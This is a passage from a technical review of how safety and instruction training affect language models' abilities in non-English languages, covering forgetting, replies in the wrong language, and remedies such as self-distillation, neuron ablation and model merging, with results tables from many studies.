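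Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, show a similar trade-off. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues found that safety training restored refusals in such models but lowered their scores on reasoning tests. Training on immediate refusals lowered the scores more than training on refusals that came after some reasoning. The tiny losses on Global MMLU are therefore a poor guide to how safety training affects performance on longer tasks. But neither *Safety Tax* nor the English scores in the table can show whether other languages lose more than English.

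### Different methods, very different losses

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang et al., 2026) measured general ability separately for each language. It compared standard safety training with a method that uses a model's English safety behaviour to improve its behaviour in other languages.

The method uses two copies of the same model. The student copy receives a harmful request in, say, Bengali and writes a reply. The teacher copy also receives the English version of the request, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's probabilities for each word piece closer to the teacher's, with more weight on the pieces where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees. Nobody has to write or translate example replies. The training requests were in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali.

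The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The knowledge exam is again a multilingual MMLU with four options, this time in 15 languages. The safety column is an average over ten languages and counts both harmful and unusable replies.

| Training | Harmful or unusable replies | Knowledge, all languages | Knowledge, Swahili | Maths, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 48.2 | 36.4 | 30.4 |
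| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.5% | 17.7 | 13.7 | 4.0 |
| DPO | 8.4% | 41.5 | 17.4 | 34.8 |
| Self-distillation | 2.0% | 48.2 | 36.3 | 29.2 |

DPO lowered knowledge scores much more in Swahili, Yoruba and Bengali than in English, a difference that an English-only check would miss. The English score fell from 62.5 to 61.6, while the Swahili score halved and the Yoruba score fell from 30.6 to 13.0. The Bengali score fell from 38.5 to 30.7, even though Bengali was among the training languages.

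However, a score of 17.4% is below what guessing would give, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer rather than that it forgot Swahili. Its score on maths problems in Swahili also rose slightly. At least part of the loss therefore looks like masking. But maths scores fell in other languages, from 60.4 to 46.8 in Thai and from 33.2 to 19.2 in Telugu, so masking of exam answers may not be the whole explanation.

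The self-distillation result is strong evidence against displacement as the cause of these losses. After self-distillation, the same 8-billion-parameter model was safer than after DPO and kept its Swahili knowledge almost unchanged, so it had the capacity for both. The method has an advantage, though, because it passes on refusals the model already produces in English. Teaching safety to a model that had none would take more capacity.

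The details of training mattered a lot even within this method. When Qin and colleagues gave the teacher a ready-made refusal instead of the English request and the instruction to reason, the average knowledge score fell to 18.6. The rate of harmful or unusable replies was 11.6%, so the greater loss of knowledge did not make the model safer.

DPO affected other models much less. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 fell from 58.3 to 58.0 on the knowledge exam, and its Swahili score barely changed. The heavy loss in Llama 3 is therefore not an inevitable result of safety training at this size. Qin and colleagues searched over a wide range of learning rates, so some of the difference between models may come from the settings they selected.

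Their results for Qwen 3 also show that a high failure rate on safety tests can reflect poor command of a language more than a tendency to comply with dangerous requests. After self-distillation, the 8-billion-parameter version still failed on 67.6% of the harmful requests in Swahili. Only 6.7% of its replies were harmful, while 61.0% were unusable, often because the model could not write coherent Swahili.

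### Harmless training can weaken safety

If safety and multilingual ability interfere with each other, training for ability should sometimes damage safety. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues tested this in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 1,000 harmless questions and answers. They also translated the examples from English into eight other languages and trained a separate set of models in each. They then measured how often the models complied with 440 harmful requests.

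The effect depended on the model, the training language and the language of the request. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 complied with 30.2% of the English requests before fine-tuning, 65.5% after fine-tuning on the harmless data in English, and 76.8% after fine-tuning on it in Hindi. English training hardly changed how often the 4-billion-parameter version complied with English requests, but Portuguese training roughly quadrupled its compliance with Portuguese requests.

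Some models instead complied with fewer harmful requests. After training in Hindi, the smallest Qwen 3 model complied with 4.8% of the harmful requests in Hindi, down from 42.3%. This was probably not an improvement in safety, because the model also became less likely to help with harmless requests. Across the six models, changes in compliance were not consistently related to changes in knowledge scores. A developer could therefore see a stable knowledge score after fine-tuning and miss a large change in safety.

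Automatic classifiers can exaggerate how much fine-tuning changes a model's safety. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned a TinyAya model on 600 harmless instructions, each in English, Korean and Chinese. A classifier then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before fine-tuning, with no detectable rise in English. The share of Korean answers to harmless requests that it flagged also rose by 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that the classifier was reacting partly to a change in style.

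Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the training runs without knowing which version of the model had written each one. They found increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the classifier's 14.1. One of the researchers also read Korean answers and found no significant increase. The loss of safety in Korean is therefore probably real but smaller than the classifier measured.

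When Nikkumbh and colleagues replaced the Korean examples with more English and Chinese ones, the flagged share in Korean still rose to about 18%, so the Korean examples did not cause the rise. The model was not short of room either, since by the earlier storage estimate the 1,800 answers would take up less than 0.01% of its capacity.

Random parameter changes as large as those from fine-tuning had no detectable effect on the Korean score. This supports drift over displacement and suggests that the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

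A small amount of extra data prevented most of the damage. The researchers added five copies of each of 47 refusals from the original model to the harmless training set. After fine-tuning, the flagged share in Korean was between 6.2% and 8.9%, close to where it had started. General task performance was not detectably different from fine-tuning without the refusals, but needless refusals in English rose from 9.6% to between 13.2% and 15.2%.

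## Is the lost ability gone or only hidden?

Safety training may have hidden some abilities rather than removed them. The smaller Llama model's switch away from French may be one example. If an ability is only hidden, researchers should be able to bring it back without further training by changing the prompt, blocking unwanted words or switching off a small part of the model.

### Replies in the wrong language

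Masking is most visible when a model answers a Korean question in English. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this problem that covers 15 languages. Software identified the language of each line, and a reply passed only if every line was in the user's language.

They compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, 98.5% of replies passed before instruction tuning, but only 6.0% passed after it. Llama 3's pass rate fell from 94.7% to 12.1%. The pass rate of Command R, a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere, rose from 85.9% to 99.6%.

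The base models' replies show that the Llama models could write in these languages before instruction tuning. The replies were not necessarily good answers, because a model that continues a Korean question with more Korean text passes the test even if it never answers the question.

To find out whether English data was responsible for the change, Marchisio and colleagues trained the Command R base model themselves:

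| Version of Command R | Replies entirely in the user's language |
|---|---|
| Base model | 86.2% |
| After English SFT | 77.8% |
| After English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3% |
| After multilingual SFT | 98.3% |
| After multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9% |
| Base model with five sample answers in the prompt | 99.0% |

English-only training made wrong-language replies more common. Multilingual training nearly eliminated them, even though 90% of the multilingual SFT data was in English. The drop after English-only training was about 12 points, far smaller than Llama's, so English data probably explains why Llama's result dropped but may not explain the full size of the drop.

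The model could still write in other languages after English-only SFT. When an English prompt explicitly asked for a reply in another language, 78.3% of replies passed, about the same as the 78.2% after multilingual SFT. The five sample answers are also good evidence that the ability was hidden, in this case in the base model, because they were never in the language being tested and so could not have taught it to the model.

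Fixing the problem did not require a larger model either. The instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 passed 99.0% of the time across all 15 languages, compared with 46.0% for the Llama 3 model of the same size.

### Where the switch to English happens

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one, partly at random. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 of Command R's replies to Chinese prompts and found that the model tended to switch to English where the probability was spread most widely. It was choosing among 3.6 tokens on average at those points, compared with 1.6 elsewhere. The sample contained only nine switches, but later work on other models also found that the right language was usually still available.

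*Language Confusion Gate* (2025) looked at points in the output of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 where a token from another language was among the candidates. That token was the most likely choice 56.7% of the time. But a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time, so software could keep the reply in that language by blocking tokens from other languages, without changing any of the model's parameters. A token in the right language can still be the wrong word, so the 99.3% figure is only weak evidence of how good the reply would be.

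In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) traced how the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 comes to reply in the wrong language. The model processes each token in a series of layers, and they estimated which next tokens it would predict after each layer. English tokens dominated in the early and middle layers, even when the model went on to reply correctly in Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Turkish. Tokens in the user's language overtook English in the last few layers when the model replied in that language, but not when it replied in the wrong one.

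The researchers then changed only the token at which the model switched language, replacing it with the one chosen by a version tuned on multilingual data. The share of replies entirely in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. One token carries very little information about Arabic or Turkish, so the original model must already have been able to write most of the rest.

Nie and colleagues next ran an experiment that used no outside help while the model was writing. Each layer contains 14,336 neurons, small units that make some next tokens more likely and others less likely. They looked for neurons that strongly raised the probability of the wrong-language token in the original model but mattered much less in the multilingual version. Switching off 100 of them raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%, averaged over 14 languages. The share reached 97.1% for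 Portuguese but only 40.3% for Korean.

Llama 3 wrote more Arabic and Hindi after some of its neurons were switched off. Neither displacement nor forgetting can explain this, because switching off neurons teaches a model nothing and leaves it with a little less capacity. Accuracy fell only slightly on two other tests, by 0.2 points on recognising sentiment and by 1.5 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

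Lee, Woo and colleagues (2025) found in *Controlling Language Confusion in Multilingual LLMs* that training can also correct this problem. They suspected that ordinary training does too little to discourage mixed-language text. As SmolLM2, a small open model, was pretrained, its prediction loss fell for both Korean replies and replies that mixed Korean with other languages, so the model was learning to produce both.

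They therefore used odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a model to reproduce a preferred reply while making a rejected one less likely. The training data paired each of about 10,000 Korean prompts with a preferred Korean reply and a rejected English one. They tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at several temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens. The share of sentences written almost entirely in Korean rose from 30.4% to 98.8% at a high temperature, and from 93.8% to 99.9% at a more usual one.

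Scores on a Korean knowledge test did not fall significantly, so the model had room for both the knowledge and the new behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on the Korean replies alone worked nearly as well, so the penalty may not be essential. These results are weaker evidence than the neuron experiment that the ability was only hidden, because training included Korean replies and may have improved the model's Korean.

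### Solving a problem without writing the solution

Wrong-language output is also common in reasoning models. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, gave Qwen 3 models 70 competition maths problems in each of several languages, with instructions in the same language to reason only in that language. The models made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt counted as delivered if it met three conditions:

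delivered = correct answer + reasoning in the requested language + finished without looping or running out of space

In Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian, the 4-billion-parameter model got the right answer at least once for 90.6% of the problems, close to its 92.9% in English. But it gave a solution in the problem's language for only 35.7%. It did so for every problem it solved in Chinese and Russian, but for almost none in Spanish and none in French or Arabic, because it reasoned in English instead. The 8-billion-parameter model solved slightly more problems (92.6%) but gave solutions in the problem's language for fewer (30.6%).

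Li and colleagues also tested Icelandic, Swedish, Swahili, Tamil and Urdu. The smaller model delivered no solutions in any of these languages, although it solved 92.9% of the problems in Swedish and 54.3% in Swahili. Masking can explain the missing Swedish solutions. In Swahili, the model also failed to solve many problems that it could solve in English, so its choice of output was not its only difficulty with the language.

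These figures describe the language of the reasoning, not of the final reply, so a user who reads only the reply might not notice the problem. Solving a Spanish problem in English shows that the model understands Spanish, but not that it can write a long mathematical argument in Spanish.

To see whether the model could learn to do so, the researchers fine-tuned it on 43,218 worked solutions in six languages, about 7,000 in each, then continued training with two forms of reinforcement learning. The table gives averages for the five main non-English languages. The first three columns of figures are shares of individual attempts, and the last is the share of problems delivered at least once in 16 attempts.

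| Version of the 4-billion-parameter model | Correct | In the requested language | Unfinished | Problems delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 35.7% |
| After multilingual SFT | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 84.6% |
| SFT, then reward for correctness | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 15.4% |
| SFT, then reward for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 81.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning more than doubled the share of problems delivered. A few thousand examples are too few to teach a model Arabic or French from scratch, so the model must have drawn heavily on what it already knew. But the share of problems solved at least once fell from 90.6% to 85.1%, and the share of correct attempts fell by about 15 points. The model also got stuck more often in languages other than English. In one Arabic solution, it repeated the same sentence 442 times.

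### Did adding languages cost accuracy?

The fall in accuracy may not be a trade-off between maths and languages, because it also occurred without the extra languages. When Li and colleagues trained the same released model on 9,800 English solutions, its accuracy on English problems fell by 9.2 points, compared with 8.8 after multilingual training. Five more models, each trained on solutions in one non-English language, had similar English accuracy.

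English-only training also lowered accuracy on problems in the other five languages by 11 to 15 points, and the model still produced nothing in Spanish, French or Arabic. Leaving out the other languages to protect the model's maths would therefore have had almost no benefit.

The runs used different batch sizes and amounts of data, so the comparison is not exact. But those differences make displacement less likely. The multilingual run used more than four times as much data and covered five more languages, so it should have reduced English accuracy more if the model had lacked capacity.

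Li and colleagues think the new solutions overwrote part of the extensive maths training Qwen 3 received before release. They call this "displacement", but "drift" fits better because they attribute the loss to further training rather than a lack of room. Errors in the data are another possible cause, since about 18.5% of the English source solutions had a wrong final answer. But the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy still fell from 78.1% to 66.0%, even though the team filtered out wrong answers before training it.

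### The same accuracy with and without the language

The two reinforcement learning runs provide a more direct test of competition. Both started from the model that had been through multilingual SFT, and both used maths problems in six languages. One run rewarded only correctness:

reward = c

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other run also used a language score ℓ, which ranges from 0 to 1 according to how much of the reasoning is in the requested language. In its first phase, the reward was

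reward = 0.7c + 0.3ℓ

Under this rule, a wrong answer in the right language still earned up to 0.3, and such answers collected 44% to 82% of all the reward. The researchers therefore changed the rule for the second phase:

reward = c × (0.7 + 0.3ℓ)

A wrong answer now earned nothing, a correct answer in the wrong language earned 0.7, and a correct answer in the right language earned 1.

Both runs nearly eliminated unfinished solutions and produced models with almost equal accuracy, 60.5% and 60.1%. But the first model reasoned in the requested language in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 99.8% for the second. The runs also differed in batch size and maximum reply length, but those differences are unlikely to explain a 91-point gap.

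If reasoning in five more languages had used capacity that the model needed for maths, the second model should have been clearly less accurate. With 70 problems and one run of each kind, the study could have been too small to detect a difference of a few points, but not a severe trade-off. At this level of accuracy, a 4-billion-parameter model had enough capacity for both maths and reasoning in the extra languages.

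The result does not show whether the same model could match the released version's 76.2% accuracy while reasoning in all five languages, because neither run recovered what the model lost in SFT. The released model did combine accurate maths with reasoning in Chinese and Russian, so the two do not generally conflict in languages other than English.

### Is reasoning in English still better?

In a larger comparison, Dobler and colleagues repeated their puzzle training with a reward for reasoning in the language of the puzzle instead of English, and the models scored modestly lower. The versions that reasoned in English scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher on average, depending on the model, when trained on one language at a time, and 6.6 points higher when trained on all 11 languages together.

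Reasoning in English instead of the question's language helped much more for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, German, Chinese or Japanese. Dobler and colleagues suggest that reasoning in English partly makes up for weaker ability in the other language. If so, part of the ability to reason in Bengali is missing rather than hidden. Training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to reason in Bengali even lowered its average score on easy maths, while training it on the same Bengali puzzles with English reasoning raised the score.

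Changing the language by prompt alone can cause a larger loss of accuracy. *LANG* (2026) reports that prompting raised the share of reasoning in the right language from 23.3% to 85.1% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, but accuracy dropped by 11.3%. The paper's own method, reinforcement learning with hints, improved reasoning while keeping the language almost perfectly consistent. If training can reduce the loss without adding parameters, at least part of the loss comes from too little training rather than too little capacity.

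Prompts can also fail to reveal an ability that the model has. When Li and colleagues gave the released 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 a problem in English and told it to reason in Chinese, it never did. When the problem was in Chinese, it reasoned in Chinese 99.6% of the time.

### Can a prompt restore lost grammar?

Masking explains lost grammar less easily than it explains wrong-language replies. Chen and Jumelet gave both versions of each model a cue naming the test sentence's language, written either in that language or in English. The table shows average accuracy for the largest model in each of the six families.

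| Cue before the sentence | Base models | Post-trained models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 78.3% | 3.5 points |
| In English | 83.6% | 80.1% | 3.4 points |
| In the tested language | 84.0% | 80.6% | 3.4 points |

The cue in the tested language raised the base models by 2.1 points and the post-trained models by 2.3, closing only about 5% of the gap. If post-training had merely hidden the grammar and the cue had uncovered it, the post-trained models should have gained much more than the base models.

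With a cue in the tested language, the post-trained Llama 3 scored 82.1%, below the 83.2% its base model reached with the same cue. Comparing that 82.1% with the base model's score without a cue (80.9%) would make the recovery look complete.

The gap shrank by about a third in the Llama 3 and TinyAya families and by about two fifths in Qwen 3.5, barely changed in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and grew from 9.5 to 10.3 points in Gemma 4. Masking may explain some of the loss in the three families where the gap shrank. But their gaps were only one or two points at the start, and changes of around half a point could be noise.

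The cue helped post-trained models most in low-resource languages. It raised their accuracy by an average of 2.8 points in the 23 bottom-tier languages with a full translation of the cue, but by almost nothing in high-resource languages. Chen and Jumelet conclude that tests without a cue underestimate what models know about low-resource languages. That seems right, but it does not mean that post-training hid the knowledge, because they calculated these gains by language only for post-trained models. The base models may have gained just as much.

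The reply-based version of the test points to another kind of hidden knowledge. The post-trained Llama 3 model scored 79.2% by probability but 57.3% by reply. The gap was larger in the base model, at 80.9% and 54.5%, so post-training did not create it.

Chen and Jumelet also found that, in four of the six families, languages with a larger alignment tax tended to have a smaller gap between the two kinds of score. They infer that the languages that lose most are not those with the most hidden knowledge. But both measures depend on the post-trained model's probability score, and a low score raises the tax and narrows the gap. This weakens their argument, because some negative relationship would appear even if the tax and the hidden knowledge were unrelated.

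Unless the chat format accounts for most of the remaining 3.4 points, post-training probably did weaken the models' grammar, through either drift or displacement.

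## What causes the forgetting, and can it be avoided at the same size?

If displacement causes forgetting, the loss should depend on how much new material a model has to store relative to its size. If drift causes it, the loss should also depend on details of the training, such as the wording of the instructions or the source of the replies. Researchers can test this by training the same model in different ways.

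### More data, more forgetting

Translation experiments cover the widest range of dataset sizes. Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned five models with 175 million to 8 billion parameters. Two are M2M-124 models, which can only translate, and three are general assistants from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The small dataset had 117,000 sentence pairs, with English paired with Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. The large one had 54 million, with English paired with Javanese, Malay and Tagalog. They also tested language pairs missing from the training data, such as German to Czech or English to Indonesian.

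Most models forgot little after training on the small dataset. All of them forgot more after training on the large one, and some scores of the translation-only models fell almost to zero. Within each family, the larger model forgot less. The two datasets also differ in languages and quality, so Liu and Niehues drew samples of three sizes from the large one to isolate the effect of size. Scores hardly changed with 12,000 sentence pairs per language pair. Forgetting began at 120,000, mainly in translation into a language missing from the training data, and was severe at 1.2 million.

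Displacement and drift both predict this pattern. The smallest model may have run out of capacity. At 30 tokens per translation and one bit per token, 54 million translations contain about 1.6 billion bits, while a model with 175 million parameters can store roughly 350 million bits. But more data also means more training steps in which the parameters can drift.

Forgetting also occurred when the model had plenty of capacity for the new data. After training on the small dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 became worse at translating pairs such as German to Czech. By the same estimate, the dataset's 117,000 translations would fill less than 0.1% of the model's capacity.

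### A loss that depended on the instructions

Llama's main problem was that it translated into the wrong language. In pairs without English, 85.1% of its translations were in the requested language before training, but only 22.1% were afterward. Every German sentence in the training data came with an English translation, so the model had learned to respond to German in English. Its average score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, fell from 63.8 to 57.2.

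Liu and Niehues repeated the training but wrote each instruction in the target language instead of English. 82.0% of the translations were then in the right language, and the COMET score rose to 70.9, well above where it had started. Scores on the language pairs in the training data were as good as before. The model therefore had enough capacity for both the new training and the pairs it had seemed to forget.

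The result was less clear for a much smaller model, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The researchers trained it on the large dataset, once with ordinary instructions and once with short codes for the languages. For translation into Indonesian, which was not in the training data, the average COMET score rose from 64.0 to 65.3 with instructions but fell to 60.9 with codes. A second measure, which counts matching word sequences, fell from 8.0 to 6.8 with instructions and to 5.2 with codes. Ordinary instructions reduced the forgetting but may not have prevented all of it.

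Even the smallest translation-only model could avoid some of its losses. Training on the large dataset lowered its COMET score on new combinations of familiar languages from 60.5 to 53.0. Adding a training objective that gave sentences with the same meaning similar internal representations more than offset this drop. Translation into Indonesian still had losses of more than ten points, so displacement remains possible there.

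Translation training resembles alignment in some ways. It is a later stage of training, it centres on English, and it can make a model switch into English, as English-only SFT did to Command R. But it teaches a single skill and involves no preferences or refusals. Few alignment datasets come near 54 million examples, so the small dataset is a closer match, and the most severe losses are weak evidence of how large an alignment tax is likely to be.

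In *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models*, Aggarwal, Damle and colleagues (2024) studied instruction tuning itself, but in the opposite direction. They trained models that already followed English instructions on MultiAlpaca, a set of instructions in 11 other languages, then checked whether the models' English had got worse. The scores below are averages over five English tests, on a scale from 0 to 1.

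| Model | Earlier English training | English score before | English score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Alpaca | 0.343 | 0.371 |
| Mistral 7B | Developer's own | 0.449 | 0.332 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 0.247 | 0.265 |
| Llama 3 8B | Developer's own | 0.372 | 0.178 |

MultiAlpaca's creators took their starting tasks from Alpaca, an English dataset. Models already trained on Alpaca improved in English after learning the same kinds of task in other languages, while the model developers' own versions got worse. The developers' versions started out better in English but finished below the Alpaca-trained ones, so they lost more than their initial advantage.

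Aggarwal and colleagues attribute the damage to new instructions that differed from the old ones, which changed the models' internal representations more than similar instructions did. They tested only a few pairs of datasets, so other differences between the datasets may have contributed. Still, adding the same 11 languages to models of the same size did not always harm English.

### Do smaller updates cause less forgetting?

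Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the adapter method that Thinking Machines Lab tested, might seem a natural way to limit the damage because it restricts how training can change a model. Most of a model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix independently. LoRA leaves the original matrix W fixed and learns two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to W:

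new matrix = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting Liu and Niehues used, B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. After training, a developer can add the product to W, so the finished model is no larger than the original.

Liu and Niehues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model forgot about as much with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. The Llama model that switched into English was also trained with LoRA. Biderman and colleagues had earlier found that LoRA reduced forgetting when models learned programming and mathematics. Liu and Niehues suggest that learning translation requires a smaller change than learning those subjects, since their models could already translate well.

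LoRA restricts the form of the change to each weight matrix, but the change can still have a large effect on the output. A rank-8 update is evidently enough to make a model answer German prompts in English.

Some languages also seem more vulnerable than others. Khelli, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2025), in *What Causes Knowledge Loss in Multilingual Language Models?*, trained LoRA adapters of different ranks on 52 languages and found more forgetting in languages with non-Latin scripts. Gemma 3's large loss in Hebrew fits this pattern, although languages with non-Latin scripts often also have less training text.

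### How far do the outputs move?

If the number of trained parameters doesn't determine forgetting, the change in the model's behaviour might. The usual measure of this change is the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence. With only two possible outcomes, it is

divergence = p × log₂(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

where p is the probability of the first outcome before training and q is its probability afterward. Suppose a base model continues a French prompt in French 90% of the time and in English 10% of the time. If training lowers the French share to 80%, the divergence is 0.05 bits. If the share falls to 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits, and if it falls to 10%, 2.54 bits. The divergence is zero only when the probabilities have not changed.

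Shenfeld and colleagues measured this divergence on prompts from the new task, which a developer can do without testing every older ability. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with dozens of settings. They then tested abilities such as programming, common sense and general knowledge. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

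The relationship was even closer in a small image network, where the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation. Measures of how far the parameters had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. Large parameter changes sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes caused a lot. The direction of a change seems to matter as well as its size, as with TinyAya's safety in Korean.

The network had learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits. Its new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 2, 4 or 8. Many sets of answers were therefore entirely correct, and the researchers could calculate which set was closest to the network's original outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on that set harmed clothing recognition less than reinforcement learning did, while fine-tuning on an arbitrary set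 of correct answers harmed it more.

Capacity therefore did not limit this network, but it could still affect larger models. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence damages older abilities, and they list capacity limits among the possible reasons. They also did not test whether the language models got worse in languages other than English.

### Learning from the model's own replies

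Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because the model learns from replies it already gives fairly often. Suppose a model gives one correct reply 40% of the time, another correct reply 10% of the time and a wrong reply the other 50%. Rewarding only correctness should remove the wrong reply and raise the two correct replies proportionally, to 80% and 20%. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher that always gives the second correct reply would instead raise that reply from 10% to 100%.

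Either way, the model is now always correct, but its new behaviour diverges from the old by 1 bit in the first case and 3.3 bits in the second. These figures weight each reply by its new probability instead of its old one. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same weighting in a proof that, under simplified conditions, reinforcement learning finds the closest fully correct solution. In the image network, this version of the divergence predicted forgetting almost as well as the other.

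*Retaining by Doing* shows how large the difference can be in practice. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 after training on one task at a time. Supervised fine-tuning used replies from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The other tasks included mathematics and two safety tests. A negative loss is a gain.

| New task | Gain, SFT | Loss on other tasks, SFT | Gain, reinforcement learning | Loss on other tasks, reinforcement learning |
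|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 points | 27.8 points | 18.4 points | 3.4 points |
| General knowledge | 11.1 points | 38.5 points | 14.6 points | −0.2 points |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 points | 36.4 points | 60.4 points | −0.5 points |

The model learned more from reinforcement learning on general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, and lost almost no ability elsewhere. On instruction following, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting, but the model also learned less, so that comparison is not between equally skilled models.

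Reinforcement learning's advantage came more from training on fresh replies from the model itself than from the kind of penalty that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on correct replies that the model had written before training still caused severe forgetting, but collecting new ones at the start of each pass through the data prevented most of it. This takes less computation than reinforcement learning, which needs new replies at every step.

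The same experiments cast some doubt on divergence as a general predictor of forgetting. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.52. For example, when a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned general knowledge, training on its own earlier replies produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points. Training on another model's replies produced a larger divergence of 9.2 but a smaller loss of 11.9 points.

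The correlation combines tasks with very different scales. After supervised fine-tuning, divergences were about 800 or more on the arithmetic puzzles but below 50 on general knowledge, so the correlation is not a like-for-like check of the 71% figure. Even so, the version with the smaller divergence may not be the one that has forgotten less.

*Retaining by Doing* found in a simple simulation that reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting when the new behaviour is far from anything the model already does. The same could happen in safety training, because reinforcement learning has few refusals to reward when the base model almost never refuses. Developers usually teach such behaviour with supervised fine-tuning first, and that stage may itself cause forgetting.

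### Mixing in earlier text

To rule out displacement, a remedy must fully restore a language without adding parameters or weakening alignment. Self-distillation did this for Llama 3's knowledge in Swahili, but most remedies have only partly succeeded, so displacement remains possible.

The oldest remedy is to mix some of the original pretraining text into the later training, which helped InstructGPT but left its translation scores below GPT-3's. Lin and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, a 3-billion-parameter model with public pretraining data. Averaging the parameters from before and after RLHF preserved common sense and French-to-English translation better than mixing did, even when the mix contained four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Mixing did better only on reading comprehension.

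Lin and colleagues point out that the added text, about 400 million tokens, was only 0.03% of the model's pretraining text. If a language made up 0.01% of the pretraining text, a random sample of 400 million tokens would contain about 40,000 tokens of it. To protect such a language, a developer would have to include far more of it than its share of the pretraining text.

But training on more text in a language does not necessarily protect every ability in it. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 base model on another 25 billion tokens in 32 languages. The model became better at predicting text in those languages, but its average reading comprehension accuracy in them fell from 69.9% to 60.2%.

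Resetting six of the model's 34 layers to their original values raised accuracy to 66.1% and kept most of the improvement in text prediction. This recovered much of the lost comprehension without adding parameters, but it also lowered translation scores by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale, so the changes to those layers had helped translation.

Ahuja and Blevins had more success when they trained a separate model for each of five language families and kept those six layers fixed throughout. Average comprehension reached 71.2%, slightly above the original model's score. However, they were continuing pretraining rather than aligning the models, and splitting the languages among five models makes the task easier for each one. The result shows that protecting a small part of a model can prevent a loss, but a developer would first need to find which part matters for each ability.

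### Averaging and merging models

Developers can also combine finished models without further training. Lin and colleagues averaged each parameter's values from before and after RLHF:

averaged parameter = (1 − α) × value before + α × value after

Changing α gives a range of compromises between the two models. Averaging only the first third of the layers improved both the reward and the other abilities, perhaps because these layers handle basic features of words that every task needs. Lin and colleagues therefore gave each third of the model its own α.

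Lin and colleagues applied their method to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, and its French-to-English translation score rose from 36.6 to 37.2. In this case, the model recovered some ability without losing alignment, at least as judged by GPT-4. But they say their method reduces the alignment tax without eliminating it. French-to-English translation also tests a model's understanding of French more than its ability to write it.

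Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, went further and added new language training to an existing assistant. They first trained base models on about 3.5 billion tokens each of Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish. They then merged each one with the official assistant version of the same model. One of their methods, task arithmetic, treats each kind of training as a change to the base model and adds the changes together:

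merged = base + w₁ × (assistant − base) + w₂ × (language model − base)

The weights w₁ and w₂ control how much of each change to include. A simpler method takes a weighted average of the models. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3. The language scores are averages over multiple-choice tests, and the instruction scores come from IFEval, which checks formal requirements such as including a certain keyword.

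| | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language score, base model | 51.0 | 61.8 | 62.8 | 68.6 |
| Language score, official assistant | 44.1 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| Language score, weighted average | 55.8 | 58.8 | 62.7 | 65.9 |
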